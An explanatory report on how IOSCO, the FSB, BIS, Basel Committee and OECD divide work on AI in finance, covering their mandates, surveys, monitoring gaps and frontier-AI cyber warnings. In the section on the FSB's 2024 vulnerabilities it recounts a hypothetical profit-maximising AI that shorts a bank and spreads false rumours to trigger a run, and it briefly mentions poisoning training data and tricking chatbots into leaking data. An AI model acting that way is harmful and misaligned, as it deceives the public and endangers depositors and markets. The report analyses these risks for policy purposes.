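# How IOSCO shares the governance of AI in finance with the FSB, BIS, Basel Committee and OECD

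## The bodies and what each can do

Five international bodies do much of the shared work on artificial intelligence (AI) in finance: the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The FSB published its first assessment of the subject in 2017, and by the end of 2026 all five had written about it.

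None of these bodies can license, inspect or fine a financial firm. Those powers belong mostly to national authorities, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS). The international bodies bring authorities and governments together to agree on texts, and each authority then decides whether and how to apply them at home. The weight of an international text on AI therefore depends on who agreed to it and what they promised to do with it.

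### Basic terms

*Generative AI* produces new content, such as text, images or computer code, usually in reply to a user's prompt. *Agentic AI* plans and carries out tasks with little human direction. A generative system might draft an order to sell shares for a trader to check, while an agentic one could place the order itself. IOSCO's *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025) takes its definition of agentic systems from a BIS working paper, which emphasises planning, long-term memory and access to outside tools. The glossary in the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (consultation draft, June 2026) puts more weight on limited human oversight. The two definitions cover much the same systems, but supervisors using different definitions could reach different counts of the agents in use.

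*Third-party dependency* is one firm's reliance on an outside supplier, for instance when a bank's fraud checks run on a model that a technology company owns and hosts. *Concentration* is the reliance of many firms on the same few suppliers. The FSB draft discusses both but doesn't define them in its glossary. A bank can manage its own dependency by keeping a fallback system, and its supervisor can check that the fallback works. But no bank can see how many of its rivals use the same supplier. Only an authority with data from across the market, or several authorities that pool their data, can measure concentration.

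### The five bodies

IOSCO dates from 1983 and has its secretariat in Madrid. Its core members are the agencies that regulate brokers, fund managers, and the securities and derivatives markets they work in. The 2026 annual meeting brought together more than 200 members from over 130 jurisdictions, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026). SEBI, India's securities regulator, says in *The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO)* that the members regulate more than 95 percent of the world's securities markets. Only ordinary members, mainly national securities commissions, can vote. Exchanges, clearing houses and industry self-regulators can join as non-voting affiliates, according to IOSCO's 2019 annual report.

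Most of IOSCO's work concerns conduct supervision, the oversight of how firms treat investors and behave in markets, although its stated objectives also include reducing systemic risk. Its members' firmest commitment is on enforcement. To become an ordinary member, a national regulator must sign IOSCO's memorandum on cooperation and information exchange, which has 131 signatories, according to Mondo Visione's report of IOSCO's 2026 work programme. Members have promised much less on AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes the toolkit that IOSCO issued for supervisors in May 2026 as non-binding and non-prescriptive.

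The Financial Stability Board (FSB) covers more of the financial system than IOSCO but has fewer members. The G20 set it up in 2009, after the financial crisis, to replace a weaker forum that the G7 had created ten years earlier. It works on financial stability, the ability of the whole financial system to keep working under stress, so it covers banks, insurers, markets and payment systems together. Its decision-making Plenary has 59 representatives from 25 jurisdictions (the European Union counts as one), six from international financial institutions and eight from standard-setting and similar bodies, according to the FSB's *Organisational Structure and Governance*. National and EU authorities therefore hold about four-fifths of the seats.

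The charter of the Financial Stability Board (2012) is the most relevant text for the division of labour on AI. It asks the FSB to help align the work of the standard-setting bodies, the international groups of regulators that each agree standards for one part of finance. The FSB is to address overlaps and gaps between them and "clarify demarcations". It can also develop standards itself, but only to fill gaps that threaten financial stability, and only where no other body covers the subject or where the issue cuts across sectors, as AI plainly does. The FSB cannot order IOSCO or the Basel Committee to start or stop anything. They report to it on their work but keep their independence. The charter creates no legal rights or obligations, and the FSB's decisions are not binding. Members do commit, among other things, to implement international financial standards and undergo periodic peer review.

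The BIS, founded in 1930, is a bank that central banks own and use. It does not supervise firms. It contributes to AI policy by doing research, which has no regulatory force, and by providing other bodies with staff and offices in Basel.

One of those is the Basel Committee, which consists of 45 central banks and banking supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, according to *International organizations*, a page from the Polish financial regulator KNF. The Committee sets the main international standards for prudential supervision, the oversight of whether banks are sound enough to survive losses. Under its *Charter*, its decisions have no legal force either, but it grades its publications. The Committee expects members to write its *standards* into national rules by a set date. *Guidelines* add detail to the standards. *Sound practices* generally describe what banks or supervisors already do, and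 members need only compare them with their own practice. The FSB's charter has no such ranking, but the FSB called its 2026 text on AI "sound practices" and stated that it did not intend to establish an international standard, so a bank supervisor who knows the Basel terms will probably conclude from the label that the FSB is asking for little.

Unlike the other four bodies, the OECD has governments as its members, most of them from high-income countries. It works on economic policy in general, not just finance. Its Council can adopt decisions that bind member countries, but its 2019 AI Principles are a recommendation, which carries political weight but is not legally binding. Its reports on AI in finance provide analysis for policymakers.

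Three other bodies come up often. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) does for insurance roughly what the Basel Committee does for banking. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in difficulty and examines national financial systems, and the FSB uses the published results of those examinations as evidence in its peer reviews. The FSB reports to the G20, the forum of the largest economies' governments.

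### How the bodies connect

All of these organisations except the G20 are members of the FSB. The BIS, the IMF, the OECD and the World Bank are members as international financial institutions, while IOSCO, the Basel Committee, the IAIS and the BIS-hosted committee on payments are members as standard setters or central bank bodies. The FSB is therefore the only forum where they all meet. The BIS hosts the FSB's secretariat and helps to fund it, and also provides the Basel Committee's secretariat. The staff of these bodies work in the same city as a result, but the BIS has no say over what the bodies decide by virtue of hosting them.

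The G20 asks the FSB for regular progress reports and sometimes for particular products. In June 2026 Michelle Bowman, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said the final version of the AI practices would be a "US G20 deliverable", referring to the American presidency of the G20 that year (Financial Stability Board, 2026). The FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, also writes to the G20's finance ministers about current dangers. In August he warned them about the risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026).

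IOSCO also has a direct link to the BIS group through the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a committee of central banks that the BIS hosts. Together, IOSCO and the CPMI set standards for clearing houses, settlement systems and securities depositories. Neither could easily do this alone, because a clearing house serves the markets that securities regulators oversee and is also part of the payment system that concerns central banks. They issued their *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures* in 2012 and guidance on cyber resilience in 2016. In 2026 a joint group was examining how well these infrastructures manage the risks from outside suppliers. That work would cover an AI supplier to a clearing house, though it is not specific to AI.

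### From an international text to a firm

The IOSCO toolkit shows how non-binding guidance reaches national markets. Staff from 18 regulators gathered evidence in 2024, and IOSCO published their findings for comment in March 2025. IOSCO's Board then approved the toolkit, which came out on 25 May 2026 but changed nothing for any firm at that point. Two weeks later, the Central Bank of Ireland announced it to the Irish market in *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026), but a notice of this kind creates no duty.

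A national authority can then turn the substance of IOSCO's text into a rule, issue it as its own guidance, or give it to inspectors as a list of things to ask about. To help inspectors, IOSCO published a separate extract for on-site examinations, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026). An inspector at a brokerage might ask who is responsible for its AI systems, which suppliers they depend on and what records the firm keeps. The broker has to reply because national law gives the inspector the power to require an answer. If the inspector finds a fault, any corrective order or penalty rests on a national rule, such as one on outsourcing or record-keeping, rather than on IOSCO's text.

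Guidance can also reach firms without passing through a regulator. The FSB addressed its AI practices to boards and senior managers. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) advised financial institutions to consider measuring their governance against them, on the grounds that the practices were likely to influence supervisors. As a law firm, Skadden has an interest in saying so, but this route is plausible because institutions that expect supervisors to ask about the practices have a reason to prepare early.

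This path can stop at several points. The FSB and the Basel Committee both decide by consensus, so a disagreement among members can weaken a text or block it. A national authority may only circulate a document because it has other priorities or no staff able to test a model. It may also think its existing rules are sufficient. The toolkit leaves room for that view because IOSCO designed it to complement national frameworks, not replace them, according to A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026). Finally, the firm may decide that a practice does not apply. The FSB asks for proportionality, meaning stronger controls where a firm or an AI use carries more risk, and lets each institution judge which practices are relevant. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the final version, published on 15 October, kept this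 flexibility.

The Basel Committee's principles and standards have no legal force, but according to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*, countries widely implement them, including countries outside its membership. Lack of legal force therefore does not by itself explain why a text stalls. Basel standards also come with a deadline and reviews of whether members have met it, whereas the AI texts from IOSCO and the FSB set no deadline for adoption. The FSB's members have agreed to monitoring of "agreed commitments, standards and policy recommendations", but a voluntary menu of practices probably falls under none of those headings.

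Even a goal that the G20 explicitly backs can stall at the national stage. The Financial Stability Board's *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* (2026), which covers the G20's plan for better cross-border payments rather than AI, concludes that meaningful progress will depend on implementation in each jurisdiction. The legal scholar Hal Scott addressed a related problem, the drift between national rules, in *A Medium Term 5–10 Year Vision for the Financial Stability Board* (2023). He proposed that governments send the FSB their draft financial rules with cross-border effects, so that other G20 members could comment before the rules took effect. This would be useful for AI, where many national rules are still new, but governments would have to share their drafts routinely.

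### Shared staffing

The international bodies have few staff of their own. The FSB's secretariat has 40 people, most of them on loan from member authorities, and the Basel Committee's secretariat also relies mainly on staff from its members. Officials from the same national authorities hold several of the posts that matter for AI.

| National authority | Role in the international bodies |
|---|---|
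| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Lim Tuang Lee chaired IOSCO's Fintech Task Force, the parent of its AI working group, from March 2022 to April 2026; Ho Hern Shin leads the FSB's AI workstream |
| US Federal Reserve | Michelle Bowman chairs the FSB committee above that workstream |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission | Its staff led IOSCO's AI working group at the time of the 2025 report; Mark Uyeda became a vice-chair of IOSCO's Board in 2026 |
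| Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets | Hanzo van Beusekom now chairs the Fintech Task Force; the authority's staff also sat in the AI working group |
| Bank of England | Andrew Bailey chairs the FSB |

Seven of the 18 authorities in IOSCO's AI working group are also on the FSB's membership list: the SEC, MAS, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Japan's Financial Services Agency and the securities regulators of Brazil, France and India. Coordination is easy for these authorities because an official who receives an FSB draft can ask a colleague at the same authority whether IOSCO has already covered the point. MAS is especially well placed because it is Singapore's central bank and also supervises its banks, insurers and markets. This overlap can help the bodies align their vocabulary and timing and avoid contradicting one another.

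Shared membership cannot give any of these bodies a power it lacks, and it covers only some of the people involved. Eleven members of the IOSCO group are not FSB members, among them the securities regulators of Australia and Malaysia and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The SEC has no seat on the Basel Committee. Even within one country, the bank supervisor and the securities regulator may want different things from AI policy, and they can argue for them in separate international meetings.

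Officials also bring national preferences to these bodies. Bowman said in July 2026 that she was working with regulators around the world to emphasise innovation in banking, including the use of AI, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Bowman*. At the time she chaired the committee responsible for the FSB's AI practices, and GFMA (2026), a financial industry association, addressed its comments on the draft to her and to Ho. The chair of a body that works by consensus can influence what it takes up and how fast, but cannot impose a view. An authority with posts in two bodies can press the same view in both.

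## How the FSB and IOSCO assess and monitor AI risk

The FSB and IOSCO assess AI mainly by asking firms, regulators and outside experts, because neither body can require financial firms to hand over data. When the FSB began this work in 2017, it had almost no figures on how much firms were using AI. It has since become much more specific about what could go wrong, but in 2025 it still reported large gaps in the data.

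### The FSB's expectations in 2017

The FSB's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in financial services* (2017) drew on workshops in San Francisco and Basel. Participants included representatives of seven financial institutions, six AI firms and three large technology companies. The report describes itself as a horizon-scanning piece, and most of its forecasts are conditional.

The FSB thought a few technology companies might come to supply AI tools to much of the financial sector, because such tools tend to become more valuable as more firms use them. A supplier could then become important to the whole financial system while remaining outside financial supervision. If it became insolvent or had a long outage, many firms would lose the same service at once.

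The team also worried about firms that used the same data and trading strategies. A shock to a shared data source could affect the whole group "as if it were a single node", even if it consisted of hundreds of legally separate firms. Opaque models would add to the problem because neither firms nor supervisors could predict how the models' trades would interact. Developers were also training many of these models on data from a calm period, so they might perform badly in a crisis.

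The FSB left open whether AI would make finance more concentrated or more uniform. New firms might use AI to take business from large banks, or a large bank might use it to grow larger. Hedge funds that used machine learning to find unusual strategies could make markets more diverse, at least until too many rivals found the same ones. The FSB said little about cybersecurity, which it listed in the conclusions with data privacy and conduct as something to check in AI applications.

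### Four vulnerabilities in 2024

The FSB returned to the subject in November 2024 with *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, two years after the release of ChatGPT had drawn many firms' attention to generative AI. The report uses "vulnerability" to mean a property of the financial system that reflects a build-up of imbalances, may make a shock more likely and may lead to disruption when a shock comes. A chatbot fault would not normally qualify if it affected one bank, but it might if it affected fifty.

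Third-party dependency and concentration come first on the FSB's list. A bank's AI application may rely on a rented model, a cloud service that runs the model and specialised chips in the cloud company's data centres. Some technology companies provide several of these layers, so a bank that buys from two AI vendors may still depend on one cloud company. The FSB says the danger to the financial system depends on how widely financial firms use AI, how critical the services are and how easily firms can replace them. A service is critical if its failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, critical operations or ability to meet key legal obligations. The FSB could not establish how often AI services met that test. It also pointed to firms' dependency on coding assistants. If many firms use the same few assistants to write the software behind payments and loans, they may share weaknesses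 even in systems that contain no AI.

Market correlation can cause trouble without any supplier failing. Models that have learned from similar data are more likely to make similar predictions, so the firms using them may try to sell the same assets at the same time. Prices then fall faster, buyers become scarce and automated systems react to the fall. The FSB gave four reasons why firms might converge:

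- they imitate one another;
- outside suppliers' models may improve as more people use them;
- there may be few good alternatives;
- suppliers often keep their training data secret, so firms can share a source without knowing it.

Even a safety measure such as the "kill switch" on traders' automated systems can add to the problem, because the market loses many traders at once if they all use it in the same few minutes. But the FSB expected little effect on correlation if firms used language models mainly to draft documents and find information. It also thought AI could reduce correlation by helping firms build more customised strategies.

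AI can increase cyber risk by helping attackers write malicious software and impersonate people, and by giving them new targets in firms' own AI systems. For example, an attacker can tamper with training data or trick a chatbot into revealing confidential information. An attack can spread beyond its victim if it disables a payment system or supplier that other firms cannot quickly replace, or if it makes depositors and investors lose confidence more widely. In 2024, the FSB cited a survey in which most central bank cybersecurity experts expected generative AI to bring more benefits than risks for security. However, the FSB thought attackers might gain more in the short run because they could adopt the tools with less caution.

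Problems with models, data and governance start inside a firm. Staff may be unable to explain a model's output or check the data its developer used, so they may be slow to find and correct errors. The FSB thought serious errors could be more likely in volatile markets, when there is least time to correct them. These problems can affect the wider financial system when many firms use the same supplier. For example, an error in a credit model that twenty lenders rent could misprice loans across a whole market instead of hurting only one lender.

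Outside these four categories, the FSB discussed fraud, disinformation and *misalignment*, its term for AI systems failing to work as intended or within the law. A system with the goal of maximising profit might bet against a bank's shares and then spread false rumours to start a run on the bank. This example is hypothetical, but in May 2023 a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, probably made with AI, appeared to briefly move US share prices.

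The FSB concluded that existing financial rules already addressed many of these vulnerabilities, though it was less satisfied with the evidence on AI use. Some national authorities had data, but they tended to collect it irregularly and from narrow groups of firms.

### IOSCO's surveys

IOSCO also gathered its own evidence in 2024. In May and June it surveyed the securities regulators on its Fintech Task Force. Of the 33 members, 24 replied, each for a different jurisdiction. Six self-regulatory organisations, which are industry bodies that oversee their own members, also replied. In September and October IOSCO sent a second survey to its affiliate members, and some trade associations among them passed it on to the firms they represent. This survey drew 184 responses. IOSCO also held four roundtables in Europe, North America and Asia with financial firms, technology companies, academics and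 investor advocates.

IOSCO found that firms increasingly used AI in automated investment advice, algorithmic trading and investment research, and in compliance work such as detecting money laundering. It also reported the risks that participants cited most often, which are useful to compare with the FSB's four vulnerabilities.

| FSB vulnerability, 2024 | Risk most often cited to IOSCO, 2025 | Overlap |
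|---|---|---|
| Third-party dependencies and service provider concentration | Concentration, outsourcing and third-party dependency | Close |
| Model risk, data quality and governance | AI model and data considerations | Close |
| Cyber | Malicious uses of AI | Partial: IOSCO's heading is broader |
| Market correlations | None | FSB list only |
| None | Interactions between humans and AI systems | IOSCO list only |

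The last row shows most clearly what a focus on investors and fair markets adds. IOSCO observed that chatbots can seem human and can give convincing but inaccurate answers. Someone who trusts a broker's chatbot might put their savings into an unsuitable product. The loss could be serious for the investor and a matter for a securities regulator. It would not threaten the financial system unless it happened on a very large scale, so a body concerned only with financial stability would have little reason to look for it.

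The absence of market correlation from IOSCO's most-cited risks is not strong evidence that the risk is small, because a broker responding to a survey can't easily know whether its competitors' models are making the same trades as its own. IOSCO's method was good at finding out what firms and regulators had noticed, but less suited to measuring how large each risk was, especially since industry participation was voluntary.

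The overlapping rows are also not two independent confirmations, because IOSCO cited the FSB's 2024 report, both bodies used the OECD's definition of AI, and they share some members. Still, IOSCO's direct evidence from firms and market regulators added support for concerns that the FSB had based largely on published research and discussions.

### Monitoring and its gaps

South Africa, which held the G20 presidency in 2025, asked the FSB how authorities could track AI use and related vulnerabilities. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey of member authorities, which received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation.

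A large majority of the respondents collected data on AI adoption, most often by surveying firms. Most of these exercises were voluntary for the firms and took place at irregular intervals. Only slightly more than half of the supervisors that collected data published any totals. Some authorities used the OECD's definition of AI or the one in the EU's AI Act, some had written their own, and a few had none. If one country reports that 70 percent of its banks use AI and another reports 50 percent, the whole difference could come from the definition.

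Authorities knew less about the vulnerabilities than about adoption. Many asked firms whether they used AI from outside suppliers, but only a few asked how critical that AI was. Many collected reports of cyber incidents in general, so those involving AI were hard to pick out. Only a few collected anything on market correlation, and some of these asked firms to rank herding against other risks. Monitoring of market correlation, which individual firms are badly placed to see, was therefore especially limited.

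The FSB proposed indicators to improve this. A direct indicator measures AI use or dependency itself, such as the share of firms renting a model from one supplier. A proxy indicator measures something related that is easier to observe. For instance, some authorities already analyse job postings, which could give a rough idea of which firms are building AI systems. The FSB acknowledged that matching indicators to particular vulnerabilities was still difficult. A high adoption rate can pose little risk if firms mostly use AI to summarise documents.

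The FSB also included a case study on the suppliers of generative AI, with possible indicators of how critical a supplier's service is, how many firms rely on it, how easily they could replace it and how much it matters to the financial system as a whole. Financial firms appeared to make little use of generative AI in critical functions at that point, although they were exploring new uses. This finding is likely to become outdated quickly.

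The supplier market was also changing in ways that a single indicator would miss. Cheaper *open-weight* models, which other companies can download and run, had given firms more choice, and competition among chip makers had increased. But large technology companies were offering both the models and the infrastructure to run them, and so controlled more of the supply chain. An authority that counted only model developers could conclude that concentration was falling while its banks became more dependent on the same cloud companies.

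The FSB encouraged authorities within each country to share more data with one another. It suggested that it and the standard-setting bodies should support cross-border cooperation and work towards common categories and indicators where feasible. Under this arrangement, national authorities would do nearly all the measuring, and the international bodies would try to make the results comparable.

### A hypothetical example of concentration

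Suppose a country has ten brokers and ten banks, and six of the brokers and three of the banks rent a model from the same supplier. The securities regulator surveys the brokers and finds that 60 percent use the supplier, while the bank supervisor finds that 30 percent of the banks do. They have to pool their answers to learn that nine of the twenty firms, or 45 percent, depend on one company.

The pooled figure is lower than the securities regulator's own, but the pooled data show that one outage would affect both sectors on the same day, which neither authority could see from its own survey. Brokers that couldn't process their trades might ask their banks for emergency credit while some of those banks were dealing with the same failure.

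Pooling also requires the two authorities to ask firms the same question. If the securities regulator records the company that developed the model and the bank supervisor records the cloud company that hosts it, the same dependency will appear under two names. The bank supervisor's definition might also leave out AI built into other software. If two more banks use the supplier's model this way, the pooled count will miss them, and the true total will be 11 of 20 firms, or 55 percent.

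Even an accurate count gives every firm the same weight. If the three banks hold 70 percent of the ten banks' deposits, the 30 percent figure greatly understates how much the supplier matters to depositors. The count also doesn't distinguish a model that drafts emails from one that approves payments, or show how easily a firm could switch models. A broker with a tested alternative might lose an hour, while one that has designed its systems around a single model could need months to move. To judge how dangerous the 45 percent was, the two authorities would have to collect firm size, type of use and switching time as well as supplier names.

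The same problem exists between countries, because the major suppliers are based in only a few countries but sell to financial firms in many. The FSB is better placed than IOSCO to combine data across sectors, though it covers fewer countries.

### The 2026 cyber warnings

In his August 2026 letter to the G20, Andrew Bailey called cyber risk the most immediate concern about frontier AI, according to an FSB press release (2026). Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026) quotes him as writing that such models could change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk". The article gives the example of Mythos, a model with advanced coding and cybersecurity abilities that its developer, Anthropic, had withheld from public use.

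Bailey expected the basic mechanism that the FSB had described in 2024 to operate on a larger scale. He asked firms and technology suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). He also wanted firms to be able to rebuild critical systems on empty machines, or "bare metal". Martin compares this with a scenario in the UK's National Risk Register in which attackers overwrite the data of financial infrastructure, recovery takes years and customers who no longer trust their account balances withdraw their money. Software companies were already issuing more security fixes, but Martin reported in September that nobody had yet observed widespread attacks on the newly disclosed flaws.

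Much of Bailey's advice to firms dealt with subjects on which the standard-setting bodies had already published guidance. In 2024 the FSB listed several of these texts, including the Basel Committee's 2021 revision of its principles on operational risk for banks and the 2016 guidance from IOSCO and the CPMI for market infrastructures. The FSB's own practices on cyber incident response and recovery dated from 2020. The first two texts sensibly cover different types of institution. A message from the FSB on recovery and suppliers inevitably repeats parts of them, but it also reaches finance ministers, who are unlikely to read guidance written for clearing houses.

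Bailey also called on governments to support the safe release and deployment of advanced models worldwide, and the FSB warned that many countries lacked safeguards for this, according to Martin. Neither the Basel Committee nor IOSCO sets rules for AI developers, and a bank supervisor generally cannot stop a developer from releasing a model. The G20's governments could act, so the FSB chair is a sensible person to raise the matter. The FSB itself said only that it was looking at what it could do within its mandate and expertise, and examining how financial firms could safely use frontier models for defence.

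The August letter also raised a different kind of AI risk, which comes from investment in AI companies. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) explains that Bailey was worried about high valuations, investors' growing use of borrowed money and the increasing investments AI companies and cloud providers were making in one another. A fall in the value of one company could therefore spread to others and across borders.

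Bailey's October letter again noted the risks from AI and asked for continued vigilance. According to Basar (2026), in *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*, it also introduced the final version of the FSB's sound practices, and AI was to remain an important part of the FSB's agenda in 2027. In November the FSB's Plenary discussed the rapid growth of debt funding AI investment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先*, reported the Plenary's concern that borrowers could struggle to repay if AI valuations or revenues fell short of expectations. This subject suits the FSB because the losses could fall on banks, funds and insurers together. Surveys of AI adoption would not detect the risk, since a bank that uses no AI can still lose money on loans to AI companies.

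## What the OECD, BIS and Basel Committee contribute

The OECD and the BIS mainly supply terms and research. When IOSCO surveyed firms and regulators about AI, it took its definition of AI from the OECD and its description of agentic systems from the BIS. The Basel Committee has the narrower task of working out how AI could affect the soundness of banks.

### The OECD's principles and definition

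The OECD's AI Principles cover AI in general rather than finance specifically. Its member governments adopted them in May 2019 and revised them in May 2024. Five principles for anyone who develops or runs AI systems concern shared economic benefits, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. The OECD also makes five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and workers' skills. The 2024 revision put more emphasis on safety, including people's ability to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

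In June 2019 the G20's leaders welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's. This gave the OECD's wording political support from countries outside the OECD, including China and India. It also made the wording a convenient starting point for the FSB, which reports to the G20.

The OECD's definition of an AI system, which has six main parts, determines what its AI Principles apply to. The OECD revised the definition in 2023, partly to cover generative AI.

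| Wording | Meaning | Example in finance |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | It runs on computers, even if people design and supervise it | Software that scores loan applications |
| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Developers may state the goal, or the system may pick it up from data | A model built to predict missed payments has an explicit goal |
| "infers" | The system works out how to get from input to output, instead of only following rules that a person wrote in full | A model learns which payment patterns tend to precede fraud |
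| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | These are the typical outputs | A default probability, a draft letter, a suggested fund, a blocked payment |
| "influence physical or virtual environments" | The output can change something outside the system | A blocked payment leaves money in an account |
| "autonomy and adaptiveness" | Systems differ in how far they act alone and whether they change after release | One fraud model alerts an analyst, while another blocks payments itself |

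Most hard cases depend on how the word "infers" is read. A neural network that learns to spot suspicious transfers is AI, but a rule that blocks every transfer above €5,000 is not if a person chose the figure. The scorecards that banks have used for decades are harder to classify, because statisticians estimate from past loans how much weight to give income or existing debt. Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024) warn in *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, that broad definitions may include basic statistical models of this sort. A bank with 25 scorecards and 15 newer models could honestly report either 15 AI systems or 40, depending on whether it counts the scorecards.

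IOSCO used the OECD definition in its 2024 surveys but also asked regulators for their own working definitions. In its 2025 report, IOSCO said a common definition was "not necessary" for the report's purposes. It thought it more important for readers to understand which technologies it was discussing, since the benefits and risks depend heavily on the type of AI. Doing without a common definition is reasonable in a report that describes how brokers and fund managers use AI, but it would make adoption rates hard to compare reliably between countries.

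Crisanto and colleagues were more concerned about the lack of agreement. They found that authorities were moving towards the OECD definition, which the insurance supervisors' association considers a useful reference. The definition in the EU's AI Act is close to it but not identical, and other jurisdictions have slightly different versions, most of which are not legally binding. A bank operating in several countries may therefore struggle to say which of its systems count as AI. Crisanto and colleagues called for authorities and industry to agree on a shared vocabulary.

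### The OECD's work on finance

The OECD also examined the uses, risks and policies of AI in finance in member and non-member countries in *Regulatory Approaches to Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2024). Most authorities that responded to its survey did not plan new rules on AI in finance in the near future. Crisanto and colleagues suggest this may be because existing financial rules already address the risks and because authorities generally try to write rules that apply whatever technology a firm uses.

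The survey is good evidence of what authorities intended, but weaker evidence that their existing rules work. An authority might have no plans for new rules because it is satisfied with the existing ones, is waiting to see what other countries do, or lacks the staff to write them. The answers also predate much of the recent progress in agentic AI.

In 2024 the OECD and the FSB held a joint roundtable on AI in finance. According to the FSB, experts from the public and private sectors discussed the growing use of AI, its opportunities and risks, and how policymakers could promote safe use. The two bodies published a summary of the findings, but the roundtable did not produce a joint policy. It gave them a shared set of expert views a few months before the FSB published its assessment of AI and financial stability.

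### Three kinds of BIS work

The BIS's economists study how AI affects markets and the wider economy. They found that its effect on productivity depends on how well prepared a country is, according to Mondo Visione's *BIS Latest Update* (2026). Advanced economies are better placed to gain, though emerging economies could catch up by preparing better. This research may help central banks forecast growth, but it does not cover what supervisors should ask banks.

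IOSCO's description of agentic AI comes from the same research programme. A footnote in its 2025 report quotes two passages from BIS Working Paper 1194, *Intelligent Financial System*, which five economists published in June 2024. The first covers planning, memory and the use of tools, for instance to run code or trade. The second defines agency as the degree to which a system pursues long-term goals by acting directly in the world, "with little human intervention or specification of how to do so".

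The second passage brings IOSCO's description closer to the FSB's later definition and treats agency as a matter of degree. Neither passage provides a cut-off, so a regulator that wants to count AI agents must still decide how much independence is enough. BIS working papers express their authors' views, not the BIS's, so IOSCO's Board took this description from a text that no group of regulators had negotiated.

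The Financial Stability Institute, the part of the BIS that helps supervisors around the world improve their methods, compares what different authorities require of firms. Despite its name, it is separate from the Financial Stability Board. Its papers on AI also carry a disclaimer that the views are the authors' own.

The third kind is practical work for central banks and supervisors that want to use AI themselves. The BIS Innovation Hub develops experimental tools with them. Crisanto and colleagues mention projects ranging from detecting money laundering to extracting climate data. A global survey of AI in financial services by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF, 2026) found that private firms were deploying advanced AI faster than authorities were developing the technical capacity to oversee it. Tools for supervisors could help narrow that gap, but another set of principles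 probably would not.

### Whether finance needs its own AI rules

The Institute has examined this question several times. Prenio and Yong (2021) found in *Humans keeping AI in check* that existing requirements on governance, risk management and modelling generally covered the common AI principles. The main difference was that authorities emphasised human responsibility more when a model used AI.

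Crisanto and colleagues updated that work in 2024, focusing on newer guidance from Brazil, China, the EU, Qatar, Singapore, the UK and the US. They similarly concluded that most financial authorities had issued no separate AI regulations and that the risks were largely familiar to supervisors. The paper's summary, *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (2024), makes an exception for generative AI, which can invent facts and lead people to treat a machine as human.

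The authors did not conclude that authorities should do nothing. They identified several areas where firms might need clearer guidance or even new rules:

- who is responsible for an AI system at each stage of its life, and when a person must intervene;
- what expertise a firm needs before it uses AI in its core business;
- how well a firm must be able to explain a model;
- how it should manage the data;
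- how rules apply to new kinds of firms, or to several companies that provide one service together.

They also thought the concentration of cloud and AI suppliers strengthened the case for authorities to oversee those suppliers directly. Some jurisdictions had begun to do so, but most still relied on each financial firm to manage its own suppliers. Direct oversight may require new legal powers, so guidance to banks cannot fully replace it.

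Later papers took up some of these areas. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) dealt with models that are hard to interpret. *In data we trust?* (2026) examined privacy, quality and security in the data behind AI, and identified where supervisors could give more tailored guidance. *When machines attack* (September 2026) found that authorities were strengthening their existing cyber rules instead of creating separate ones for AI. Banks must still fix flaws and recover from attacks, but much faster. The paper also raised "sovereign access" risk, in which a decision by one supplier or government could cut off firms in several countries from a model they depend on.

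The agreement among these findings is weaker evidence than it looks, because Jermy Prenio and Jeffery Yong worked on the 2021, 2024 and 2025 papers. Existing rules may also cover AI in principle but leave banks unsure how to comply. The Basel Committee reported in 2024 that some banks were cautious about AI because they did not know what regulators expected on matters such as fairness and explainability, particularly in dealings with consumers.

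Guidance on how to apply existing rules is one way to deal with this. In the US, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of AI on 4 November 2026. EconoTimes' *OCC Issues Framework on Banks' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the agency now uses "super intelligence" as an expanded term for AI, which may make it harder to reach the shared vocabulary that Crisanto and colleagues wanted.

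### The Basel Committee's work on banks

The Basel Committee has not issued a standard specifically on AI. It has followed the technology through reports and discussions, and guides banks with its existing texts on governance, operational risk and outside suppliers.

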